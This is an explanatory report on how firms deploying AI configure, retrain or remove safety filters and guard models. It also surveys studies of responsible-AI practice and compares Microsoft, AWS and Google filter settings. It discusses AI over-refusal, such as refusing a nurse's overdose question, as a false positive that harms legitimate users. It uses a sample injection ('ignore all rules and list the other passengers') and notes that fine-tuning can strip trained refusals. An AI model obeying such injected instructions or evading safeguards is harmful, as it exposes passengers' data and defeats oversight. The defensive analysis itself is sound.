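# How firms that deploy AI adopt and adapt safety tools, and what open-weight models let them change

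## What a deploying firm can change in a safety measure

A safeguard is any measure for preventing harmful behaviour by an AI system. Some safeguards are inside the model, whose maker trains it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and limits on what the system can access. A model provider is an organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others. A deploying firm, or deployer, is an organisation that uses the model in a product or for its own staff. One company can be both. An airline that builds a chat assistant on another company's language model is only a deployer, and it starts with safeguards that others designed without that airline in mind.

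The airline might run those safeguards unchanged, adjust them, or replace them. How much it can change depends partly on its in-house capability, meaning the staff, skills, data and computing it has to evaluate, configure, train and run AI systems itself. It also depends on access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. With a hosted model, the customer sends text to a service run by the provider or a cloud company and gets text back, but never holds the weights. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the provider withholds the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A firm that downloads one can therefore change its trained refusals,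 but usually without seeing the code and data that produced them.

### One request through a customer-service assistant

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI assistant for a refund and adds an instruction to ignore all rules and list the other passengers on the flight. The airline's software can run an input filter on this message before the main model receives it. The filter may be fairly simple. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, lists several kinds of safety tool, meaning software a deployer can use to test, filter or monitor an AI system. Presidio, for instance, finds sensitive details such as passport numbers and blanks them out, while NeMo Guardrails lets a firm set up a sequence of checks around each call to the model. The filter may also be a guard model (such as Meta's Llama Guard), a separate model that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs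 as allowed or not allowed.

If the message gets through, the airline's software puts the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it and sends the whole text to the main model. If its trained refusals work, the model answers the refund question and declines to list the passengers. An output filter then checks the draft reply before the passenger sees it. The software also logs the exchange so that staff can look into complaints and spot patterns of abuse. If the assistant can also pay out refunds, the airline will want to limit that too, for instance by requiring human approval above a certain sum. Bengio and colleagues mention that a deployer can also monitor the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer.

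Filters make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless content that a safeguard blocks or flags, as when a passenger asks whether she can put a hunting knife in her hold baggage and the filter treats the question as a threat. A missed case is harmful content that gets through, perhaps because an attacker has disguised it. Many filters give each message a score, and the firm chooses the score at which to block. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines one such model, which returns a probability for whatever judgment the developer specifies. If the airline blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more, it blocks a knife question that scores 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets that question through, but also lets through a real threat that scores 0.7. The firm can ease this trade-off by spending more on computing, for example by sending messages with middling scores to a second,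 slower check.

A deploying firm should not expect to eliminate the trade-off between missing violations and blocking permitted outputs for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of characters, a guard program can enforce a policy without error if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates it. Such an algorithm is easy to write for a rule like "no sixteen-digit numbers in the reply", so exact enforcement is possible. For some other policies no such algorithm exists, even when the policy is precisely defined, and better engineering cannot change that. The proof does not show how often real filters make mistakes. Measuring that requires counting both kinds of error, since a filter that blocks everything misses no violations but also blocks every permitted output.

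### Who controls which part

When the model is hosted, the airline controls the input filter, the standing instructions, the output filter, its own logs and the refund limit, because these run in its own software. The provider controls the weights, and with them the trained refusals, and usually has its own safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behaviour, lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that a user meets besides the model itself. So the passenger's message may go through two sets of checks, and the airline can remove only its own.

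Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides these responsibilities into three layers. The platform layer includes the model and any built-in content filtering. The application layer covers how the customer configures its product and which data it connects, and the usage layer covers what people in the organisation type in and the rules they work under. The provider's share of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft operates the full stack, including the safety systems. On its Azure AI platform, where customers build their own products, Microsoft shares responsibility with them for model design, tuning and integration.

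If the airline downloads open weights and runs them itself, it controls every part of the chain, including the parts a hosted service would have provided by default. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, for its open-weight language models, warns that some firms will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of the hosted service. The airline also becomes responsible for updates. A company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as Bengio and colleagues observe, whereas a firm with its own copy has to learn of the fix and install it.

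A cloud company can also run an open-weight model and rent out access. For the customer, this is like using any other hosted model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop, notes that such a hosting service can monitor usage much as the builder of an application can. Unlike with a closed model, though, the customer could download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

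### Five levels of change

Some changes to a safeguard demand far more of the firm than others. The table sorts them into five levels, from least to most demanding.

| Level of change | Example at the airline | Access | Data | Skill and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run as supplied | It leaves a filter at its original settings | The service, or the downloaded files | None | Enough engineering to connect the parts; machines of its own if it runs the files itself |
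| 2. Change settings | It raises the score at which the filter blocks a message | A setting that the supplier exposes | A sample of real messages for testing | Someone who can weigh false positives against missed cases; hardly any extra computing |
| 3. Write one's own rules | It writes down what counts as a threat to cabin crew, and a guard model applies the text | A guard model that accepts written rules, or a main model that accepts standing instructions | Test cases, but no training set | Careful policy writing and testing; more computing per message if the guard model reasons through the rules |
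| 4. Retrain the safety tool | It trains the filter on past messages that its staff have labelled | The tool's weights, or a service for training it | Often thousands of labelled examples | Machine-learning engineers, people to label, hardware for training |
| 5. Retrain the main model | It trains the assistant's model on examples of good replies | The model's weights, or a fine-tuning service from the provider | Examples of the wanted behaviour, and safety tests for before and after | As at level 4, usually on a much larger model |

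Filters built at levels 3 and 4 can look alike from outside, but they work differently. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older method, which belongs to level 4. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) learns from what the unsafe ones have in common. The classifier never receives the policy, so if the airline decides next month that jokes about bombs at the security gate count as threats, it has to relabel examples and train the classifier again. A newer guard model takes two inputs, the text and a written policy, which is a set of plain-language rules that the model reads as it classifies. The airline can edit a sentence in the policy, and the change applies from the next message on. This method is slower and uses more computing power because the model works through the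 rules for every message.

Labels are also harder to get than "thousands of examples" suggests. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which people may read as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. An airline's archive probably contains many such sentences. Language models can now draft labels in bulk, but according to the paper, human reviewers still have to catch the models' errors and biases. A small firm with good engineers but nobody to label examples may therefore be unable to reach level 4, even when the tool's weights are free.

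Retraining at levels 4 and 5 generally means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The firm avoids the initial training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning still takes expertise and resources, and Partnership on AI adds that it can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the intent and on how well the firm does it. Level 5 does not strictly require the weights. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service while OpenAI kept the weights, though such customers can make only the changes the service permits.

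The levels rank changes by what they require of the firm, not by how much they affect safety. An airline that sets its filter's threshold far too high has made only a level 2 change, but it may have reduced safety more than a badly done retraining would. A firm can also be at level 1 with one part of its system and at level 4 with another. The safeguards in a model used "as supplied" also vary. A hosted model may come with the provider's filters already running, while a downloaded one has its trained refusals and any safeguards the firm builds around them.

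### Adding a restriction and relaxing one

Anyone can put a filter around a model. The airline can block messages before they reach a hosted model, or hold back replies after they leave it, without the weights or special permission. But a filter cannot make the hosted model answer a question it refuses. The airline can try to relax that restriction only through its standing instructions to the model, which work only as far as the provider allows.

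Providers have set out in writing how far a deploying firm can change a model's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the firms that build on Claude operators. An operator can narrow what the model does by default. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. The model should comply without being given a reason, as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. An operator can also widen the defaults, for example by asking for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product, or by explaining that the assistant works with intensive-care teams, which should make the model readier to discuss dangerous doses of medicine. But Anthropic wants the model to treat instructions that unlock behaviour with more caution than instructions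 that restrict it, and some behaviours cannot be unlocked whatever reason the operator gives. OpenAI similarly distinguishes hard rules, which no developer can override, from defaults, which developers can change.

Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, and both acknowledge that the models do not always do so. A deployer that relies on a standing instruction, in either direction, has to test whether it works.

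A firm that holds a model's weights is not limited to the changes the provider allows. It can train refusals away or train new ones in, and Bengio and colleagues consider safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. That is reassuring when someone other than the fine-tuner runs the outside controls, but a firm that runs everything itself can remove those too. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, since Partnership on AI notes that customers have sometimes prompted or fine-tuned their way past the safeguards of closed models. The provider of a closed model can at least watch for this and cut off access.

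Loosening a safeguard does not necessarily make a system less safe, so a claim that it did needs its own evidence. A refusal can be a false positive. For example, refusing to answer an intensive-care nurse's question about an overdose protects neither her nor her patient. Tightening a safeguard can likewise do harm by turning away people with a legitimate need.

### An open tool in front of a closed model

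A firm can combine an open-weight safety tool with a closed main model, or the reverse. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight guard models that a firm runs on infrastructure it controls; OpenAI does not offer them as a hosted service. Since a guard model needs only the text, the airline could place one in front of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic as easily as in front of a model it had downloaded. An airline with its own copy of an open-weight model could also send each message to a hosted filter such as OpenAI's Moderation API. It would then have full control over the model's refusals but only limited control over the filter.

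A firm that uses an open guard model with a closed main model can change the filter up to level 4, but the provider still sets the main model's refusals. The firm needs machines and people to run the guard, and it can't inspect the main model's internal computations because it doesn't have the weights. This arrangement may well be enough for a firm that thinks its hosted model lets too much through. A guard model doesn't help if the hosted model refuses too much, so the firm would have to persuade the provider to change it, switch providers, or obtain weights it can alter.

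## Which firms take up safety tools, and what in-house skill has to do with it

The longest record of how firms use safety tools is for fairness toolkits and explainability methods, both of which predate chat assistants. A fairness toolkit, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, measures whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. An explainability method, such as SHAP or LIME, estimates how much each input (an applicant's income, say) contributed to a particular decision by the model. Most research on these tools is about predictive models, like the one a bank uses to decide who gets a loan.

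These tools are open source, and SHAP and LIME work on any model that a firm can query, even if it doesn't have the weights. If some firms use these free tools and others don't, something other than access must explain the difference.

### From unfamiliar tools to routine ones

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of responsible AI, which covers fairness, explainability, privacy and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft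 Research, and Microsoft created the Fairlearn toolkit, though they do criticize such toolkits.

In studies from before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the toolkits, and researchers often had to introduce them. Studies from 2023 on describe practitioners who audit their products with the toolkits and adapt the toolkits to their own work. Habiba and colleagues (2025), for instance, found practitioners customising SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight what mattered most to their readers. Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially at firms that helped them learn the toolkits.

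The trend is probably real, but its size is unknown. Deng and colleagues count papers rather than firms, so they can't say what share of companies uses Fairlearn. They also compare different people at different dates. Firms created more responsible-AI jobs over these years, and researchers who recruit people in those jobs will find more toolkit users. One study in the review, by Vaast, returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. The practitioners thought the field now took AI ethics more seriously, but this finding is about attitudes rather than tools.

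The trend is also mainly Western. The reviewers counted 130 papers with participants from the United States, 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and nine with participants from Asia. A later passage in the review puts the American share at 38%, far below what 130 papers would imply, so the exact figure is doubtful. Several of the nine papers with Asian participants describe technical staff who played down responsible AI because their companies put innovation first, but the sample is too small to show how common that is.

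### Using a tool without understanding it

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including people whose job is responsible AI, lack expertise or training. Choosing between fairness measures is one task that requires it. Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A 80 applicants would repay and in group B 40 would, and the bank's model approves exactly those people. One measure, disparate impact, compares the groups' approval rates. The ratio of 40% to 80% is 0.5, below the 0.8 minimum in a common American rule of thumb, so the model fails. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. That rate is 100% in both groups, so the model passes. The bank needs someone who knows what each test assumes and which of them suits lending.

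Many firms seem not to have such a person. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between these measures, and some used the toolkits anyway. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every available metric without knowing what it meant, then picked some to defend their model as fair. At the bank, that would mean reporting equal opportunity and leaving out disparate impact.

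In a 2022 study led by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because other columns, such as occupation, carry much of the same information, and without the column the firm can no longer check whether women get worse results. Data scientists in a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) similarly put too much trust in explainability charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model. A firm whose staff do this may be worse off than one with no tool, because they now have a reason to trust a faulty model.

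There is less evidence that people misuse tools than that they lack expertise. The reviewers cite only about ten papers on misuse, so it is unclear how often a poorly trained team makes these mistakes.

### Priority, time and fit

People who do have the skill may not get the time to use it. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to building the product first. At least 81 papers must report both this low priority and the lack of expertise, so counting papers can't show which of the two holds firms back more. Lancaster and colleagues (2024) interviewed practitioners who could have analysed bias more deeply, but their deadlines left time only for surface-level checks, so further training would not have helped them much.

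Adopting safety tools is harder for start-ups than for large technology companies, many of which have dedicated teams. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that staff in small businesses and start-ups recognised the value of bias assessments and explainability work, but could do little of either because of the pressure to keep the business alive.

A tool may also not suit a firm's product. More than 100 of the papers describe tools and guidelines as too general for practitioners' work. Hospital developers want tools that build in clinical guidelines and patient-privacy law, while lenders have to work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe and found that their organisations struggled to apply big technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines did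 not match the stages of building an AI system.

Existing tools fit conversational systems worst. The standard fairness libraries are for models that sort cases into categories, so they give a firm little help with a chatbot that invents an answer or manipulates a user emotionally. Practitioners want tools that can evaluate a whole dialogue, and 19 of the 161 papers propose something tailored to a particular application, sector or stage of development. Until a suitable tool exists, a firm with good engineers can adapt a general one, while other firms have to use it as it is or not at all. Poor fit therefore raises the level of skill a firm needs to benefit from a free tool.

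### Developers who build on other people's models

Few of the reviewed studies look specifically at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the older findings apply to it. The existing studies of generative AI suggest a wider knowledge gap. Fair output is hard to define when a model can write almost anything about almost anyone, and policy officers and designers told researchers they found these systems more opaque than earlier ones.

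*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the position of a deploying firm, because it studies people who build software on models that others have trained. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, of whom seven worked in large organisations, three in medium-sized ones, five in small ones and one on open-source software. They recruited most of them through Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, but only 13 of the 667 users they contacted there took part. They then surveyed 86 people in information technology through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

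Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for failures. Seven filtered inputs or outputs, and one of the seven ran Llama Guard on the model's replies. Fewer looked into risks before choosing a model. Five read about the model, for example in research papers, and three examined the data behind it. Eight relied on their model and service suppliers to have handled safety. One developer said Meta's models were popular because "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

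"Tested" can mean very different things here. One developer picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe. Another scored answers automatically and sent the low-scoring ones to human reviewers. A survey would count both as testers, which is a reason to be wary of any percentage for the uptake of safety tools, including the ones below.

Developers may also overlook dangers they have no experience of. One interviewee admitted that he only checked for problems he could foresee. Gao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, and found that 31% of the cases involved irresponsible or unintended use. Survey respondents had rated such use the least important of eight concerns, though they still rated it highly.

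Respondents rated shortages of staff and knowledge as slightly bigger obstacles to preventing failures than a lack of money. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shortage of staff and poor documentation of models both averaged 4.26, and gaps in technical knowledge averaged 4.21. Unclear rules averaged 4.01, and lack of money or time averaged 4.00. These differences are small for a survey of 86 people, and at least 64% of respondents agreed with each obstacle listed. The trade-off between a model's performance and its safety had the lowest agreement. The researchers compared how often developers used a practice against different kinds of failure, but did not compare developers who had specialists with those who lacked them. The survey therefore shows that developers feel short of skill, but not that those with the greatest shortage use fewer safeguards.

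### What product managers do

Product managers decide much of what a software team works on, so their habits are a fair indication of what gets done. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs through Prolific. Google funded the research. Just over half of the survey respondents lived in the United States and about a quarter in the United Kingdom. The table shows which steps respondents had taken towards using generative AI responsibly. They could tick several, and the last column shows how the researchers grouped the steps by how much support each needs from the organisation.

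| Practice | Share of respondents | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | High |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% | Low |
| Building in transparency, for example by documenting models | 30.7% | Low |
| Using explainability methods | 30.4% | High |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | High |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | High |
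| Adversarial testing | 14.2% | High |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to see whether it misbehaves, needs the most specialised skill of the practices listed and is the rarest. Training is an exception to this pattern, as it is the second most common practice even though the researchers count it among the demanding ones. An employee can presumably take a course even if the firm has no experts of its own.

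These are shares of individuals, not of firms. In some larger companies, product managers assumed that other teams had already checked the product, and some of those teams no doubt had. The figures therefore don't show that only 14% of companies do adversarial testing.

When asked about obstacles, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. Far fewer mentioned a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) or incentives (37%). The first answer could mean respondents lacked knowledge, but it could equally mean their employers had never told them what to do. Several interviewees also blamed the model makers. One complained that almost no open model is open enough for him to see what is inside it, including the values that went into its safety measures.

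Smith and colleagues also tested which workplace features went together with which practices. Most strikingly, the odds of doing adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high for respondents whose firms had a policy on generative AI as for those whose firms didn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not quite the same as being 14 times as likely, although the researchers put it that way. For example, if 3% of people at firms without a policy did such testing (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.45, or a 31% chance, which is about ten times the original 3%.

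Committed leaders and stated principles were also associated with every practice in the table, though mostly less strongly. Clear incentives were associated with all except privacy and transparency, which a product manager can often handle alone. The analysis adjusts for firm size and industry, so these links do not arise simply because large firms have both more policies and more testing. However, it does not include technical skill. A firm with specialists in AI security may well write a policy and run adversarial tests because it has those specialists, and in that case it would be wrong to attribute the tests to the policy.

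### Security teams and the safeguards they recommend

Security staff should be among the best placed to adopt safeguards. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, which monitor a company's networks for attacks, and all had used language models. Their employers had between fewer than 50 and more than 10,000 staff. The study's funders included Germany's federal research ministry and the company nicos AG.

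Participants recommended several safeguards that most of them did not use. Nearly all mentioned reducing invented answers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Only one participant, the head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees, reported using it, and that was to train new staff, not to check the model's security advice. Participants also recommended fine-tuning models for security work, but none had done so. Almost all agreed that a company could prevent data leaks by running models on its own machines, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services at work.

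The participants' reasons for not fine-tuning relate directly to in-house skill. One said that security centres don't have the training data, another that their staff, who are experts in network security, lack expertise in machine learning, and a third that the effort would be out of proportion to the task. About half of the participants also attributed the models' unreliable answers to missing context, which can happen when a firm's security products work badly together and engineers can't easily connect a model to the data.

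The safeguards the firms did use look much more like their ordinary work. Experienced analysts reviewed the models' output by hand, much as two people already had to approve any new plan for responding to attacks. Firms already kept each customer's data on a separate server, and they kept this arrangement for the language-model tools. Participants considered measures against data leaks the easiest because these measures built on existing practice.

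An engineer at one of the largest employers called the pressure to adopt language models immense, and Thurner and colleagues worry that competition will push firms into using them before adequate safeguards are in place. Employees also did not always follow existing rules. The head of security who used retrieval-augmented generation said that employees forwarded company data to their private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

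### Absorptive capacity and the rival explanations

In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They called this ability "absorptive capacity" and used it to explain why some firms make better use of outside knowledge than others. In their view, a company's research staff both produce inventions and maintain the company's ability to understand other people's.

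On this account, what a firm learns now makes later learning easier, so a firm that falls behind may find it ever harder to catch up, and may not even notice what it is missing. Existing knowledge helps only if it is related to what the firm is trying to learn. A firm can also employ several knowledgeable people and still have little absorptive capacity if they can't explain things to one another.

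Much of the evidence fits the idea that in-house skill affects which firms take up safety tools, though nearly all of it fits other explanations too. Free toolkits went unused for years, and some of the people who then adopted them misinterpreted the results. Security experts took up safeguards that resembled their usual work but not those that needed machine learning. Deng and colleagues also describe engineers who can't explain the results of a fairness audit to managers, and compliance staff who can't turn company principles into instructions engineers could follow.

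Start-ups do less safety work than larger firms, and the one user of retrieval-augmented generation worked for a giant company. Size may matter mostly because large firms can hire specialists, but they also have more time, computing power and lawyers. However, product managers in larger organisations were more likely to assume that somebody else was responsible.

Regulation explains the focus on privacy better than skill does. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compare practitioners' priorities, and protecting it is also the most common practice among the product managers. European law has regulated the handling of personal data for years, so a firm doesn't need unusual expertise to see why it should care. But laws seem to be better at getting firms to test than at getting them to test well. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination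 laws already applied, several studies found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed improvised. This is some of the better evidence that skill matters, because these firms had a legal reason to test and still did it badly. It isn't conclusive, since the same firms also gave the testers little support of other kinds.

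Time and budget may be the strongest alternative explanations to in-house skill. The practitioners whom Lancaster and colleagues interviewed could have done better checks but did not get the chance. Customer demand can matter too. In two of the reviewed studies, explainability work won support inside the company once customers asked for it. The same level of skill can evidently lead to quite different amounts of safety work, depending on what managers will pay for.

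Skill seems to explain how well a firm uses a safety tool better than it explains whether the firm adopts one. The misuse of fairness metrics, for example, is hard to explain without considering skill. Adoption seems to depend more on priorities, money and law, at least for tools that need little adaptation. If a firm must retrain or rebuild a tool, it can't start without the skill, so skill affects both adoption and use.

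This is a judgment about plausibility, since the surveys and interviews can't establish causation. They record people's skills, workplace and practices at roughly the same time, and cause may run in either direction. Madaio and colleagues (2024), also in the review, describe practitioners who learned about responsible AI on the job, with help from mentors and colleagues, and a firm that starts using a toolkit may acquire skill the same way. A generous budget could also produce both skill and uptake without either causing the other. The samples also mostly miss firms that never got as far as trying, because the security study admitted only people who had used language models and the study of downstream developers recruited largely on a platform for people who work with models.

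An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A large company could pick teams at random to train in a fairness toolkit and give other teams the same number of free hours. Researchers would then check whether each team used the toolkit and picked a measure that suited its product. If the free hours helped as much as the training, the skill explanation would look much weaker.

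## Safety filters on hosted models: what a customer can set

A firm with no machine-learning staff can still have a safety filter if it rents a model from a cloud company that supplies one, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google do. Customers don't get the filters' weights, but they can change some settings without training anything. How much they can change varies a lot between providers, and at Microsoft it also depends on the type of customer.

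### What each provider fixes and what it leaves open

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud platform for building AI products. Its filters check both the user's message and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filters block medium and high severity by default. Any customer can set them to block low severity as well, or to block only high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to use "annotate only", which labels harmful content but lets it through.

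Few firms can get that approval. In June 2026 Microsoft accepted requests only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and in December 2025 it had said that it was not possible to become a managed customer. Eligibility to apply therefore depends on a firm's relationship with Microsoft rather than its technical skill, so a small airline with excellent engineers may be unable to apply.

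Any customer can change other parts of Microsoft's system. They can add lists of blocked words and switch the detector for jailbreaks (messages written to get around a model's safeguards) on or off. A second detector, off by default, looks for indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in a document that the model will read. An airline whose assistant reads passengers' emails would want to turn it on, and its developers would also have to mark which parts of the input are documents.

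The airline can also set filters on an agent, an AI system that can take actions, such as looking up a booking, by calling other software. Microsoft then applies those filters instead of the ones on the underlying model, and the agent's calls to other software go unchecked unless the airline adds a check there too. Each extra check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, rents out models from several providers through Bedrock. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes the filters that customers can combine. Customers can set the strength of six content filters, block particular words and mask personal data. They can also check replies against source documents or against rules they write in ordinary language, for example that a shop's assistant may recommend only products in stock. To block conversations about a subject such as investment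 advice, customers can add a "denied topic" by naming it and defining it in up to 200 characters.

Google's Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use its Gemini models, has fewer settings and looser defaults. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety settings* gives the models' "inherent safety" as the reason and advises customers to adjust the filters only if their application consistently needs it. Protections against some severe harms are always on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples.

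The table gives the date of the documentation behind each entry, because the companies revise these pages often.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Blocks medium and high severity (Dec 2025) | Customer builds a guardrail from one or more filters (Jul 2026) | Adjustable filters off (Oct 2026) |
| Categories with grades | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm (Jun 2026) | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack (Jul 2026) | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak (Oct 2026) |
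| What the grades measure | Severity of the content (Jun 2026) | The filter's confidence that content is harmful (Aug 2026) | Probability that content is unsafe (Oct 2026) |
| Grades open to any customer | Block from low, medium or high upwards (Dec 2025) | None, low, medium or high strength (Aug 2026) | Off, block few, block some, block most (Oct 2026) |
| Blocked terms | Own lists and a ready-made profanity list (Dec 2025) | Own words and phrases, and a ready-made profanity list (Jul 2026) | Through a separate data-protection tool on Google Cloud (Jun 2026) |
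| Denied topics or custom categories | Up to three trained categories, through a separate service (Jun 2026) | Written topics (Aug 2026), at most 30 (undated) | None among the safety settings (Oct 2026) |
| Fixed | Harm filters stay in place without approval (May 2026) | Abuse detection; data retention for some models (Nov 2026) | Protection against core harms (Oct 2026) |
| Needs approval | Switching harm filters off (Jun 2026) or to annotate only (Dec 2025); changing abuse monitoring (Jun 2026) | Exemption from data retention, for eligible customers (Nov 2026) | None listed for the adjustable filters (Oct 2026) |

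Google may be less permissive on its business platform than the last entry suggests. According to an error message in a customer's post, *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, the setting that blocks nothing was "restricted" and available only to approved customers or those on monthly invoices. The post is undated, so Google may have since lifted the restriction.

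Of the options in the table, Microsoft's custom categories come closest to retraining a safety tool. A customer defines a category and supplies at least 50 examples, and Microsoft trains a classifier on these and on further examples generated by a language model. Microsoft's *Quickstart* gives the training time as five to ten hours. This is a level 4 change that requires neither model weights nor machine-learning engineers, though the standard version works only in English. Custom categories do not run as part of the Foundry filters. In reply to Jonathan's (2026) question on Microsoft's support forum, *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure AI Foundry Guardrails*, a moderator wrote that customers have to call custom categories from their own code, which leaves the firm to decide when to run the check and how to act on the result.

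These filters may still apply when a firm rents an open-weight model. Microsoft, for example, runs them alongside models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral that it hosts in Foundry.

### How a threshold works

The words "low" and "high" have opposite effects at Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon uses them for the strength of the filter, so high blocks the most, while Microsoft uses them for the least severe content that the filter will block, so high blocks the least. Microsoft's overview of its new portal labels the low setting "least restrictive" but describes it as flagging everything from low severity upwards, so an engineer who went by the label would set the filter the wrong way round.

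The scales also differ in whether they measure how likely text is to be unsafe or how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, but "The robot slashed me up" describes something worse. If the airline's filter goes by probability, it may block a crude insult to a steward, which is almost certainly abusive but not very dangerous, and pass a vague hint about a bomb, which is probably a joke but would be very serious if it weren't.

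On any of these scales, how many false alarms a stricter setting causes depends on the firm's traffic. In an example with invented figures, the airline's assistant receives 1,000 harmful messages and 99,000 harmless ones. A strict setting catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A looser setting catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Setting | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
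|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Looser | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |

Roughly five of every six messages the strict setting flags are harmless. It flags only 5% of harmless messages, but these outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

The looser setting flags 3,960 fewer harmless messages but misses 150 more harmful ones, so it avoids about 26 false alarms for each extra harmful message it misses. The strict setting is better if one missed harmful message does more damage than 26 false alarms. That seems likely if the harmful messages are threats to a flight, but unlikely if they are mostly rude remarks about the food.

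The break-even figure depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If they made up 0.1% of the traffic and the filter's error rates stayed the same, the figure would rise from 26 to about 266. At 10% it would fall to 2.4. Two firms with the same filter and the same views about harm could therefore be right to choose different settings if harmful messages were more common at one than the other.

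So the airline needs to know how much of its own traffic is harmful, and how often each setting blocks harmless messages or lets harmful ones through. The settings documentation from Microsoft, AWS and Google explains what each setting blocks but doesn't give error rates. Even if it did, rates measured on general conversation might not hold for passengers who ask about packing knives or "shooting" a wedding in Rome. The airline has to have people label a sample of its messages as harmful or harmless, then run the sample through the filter at each setting.

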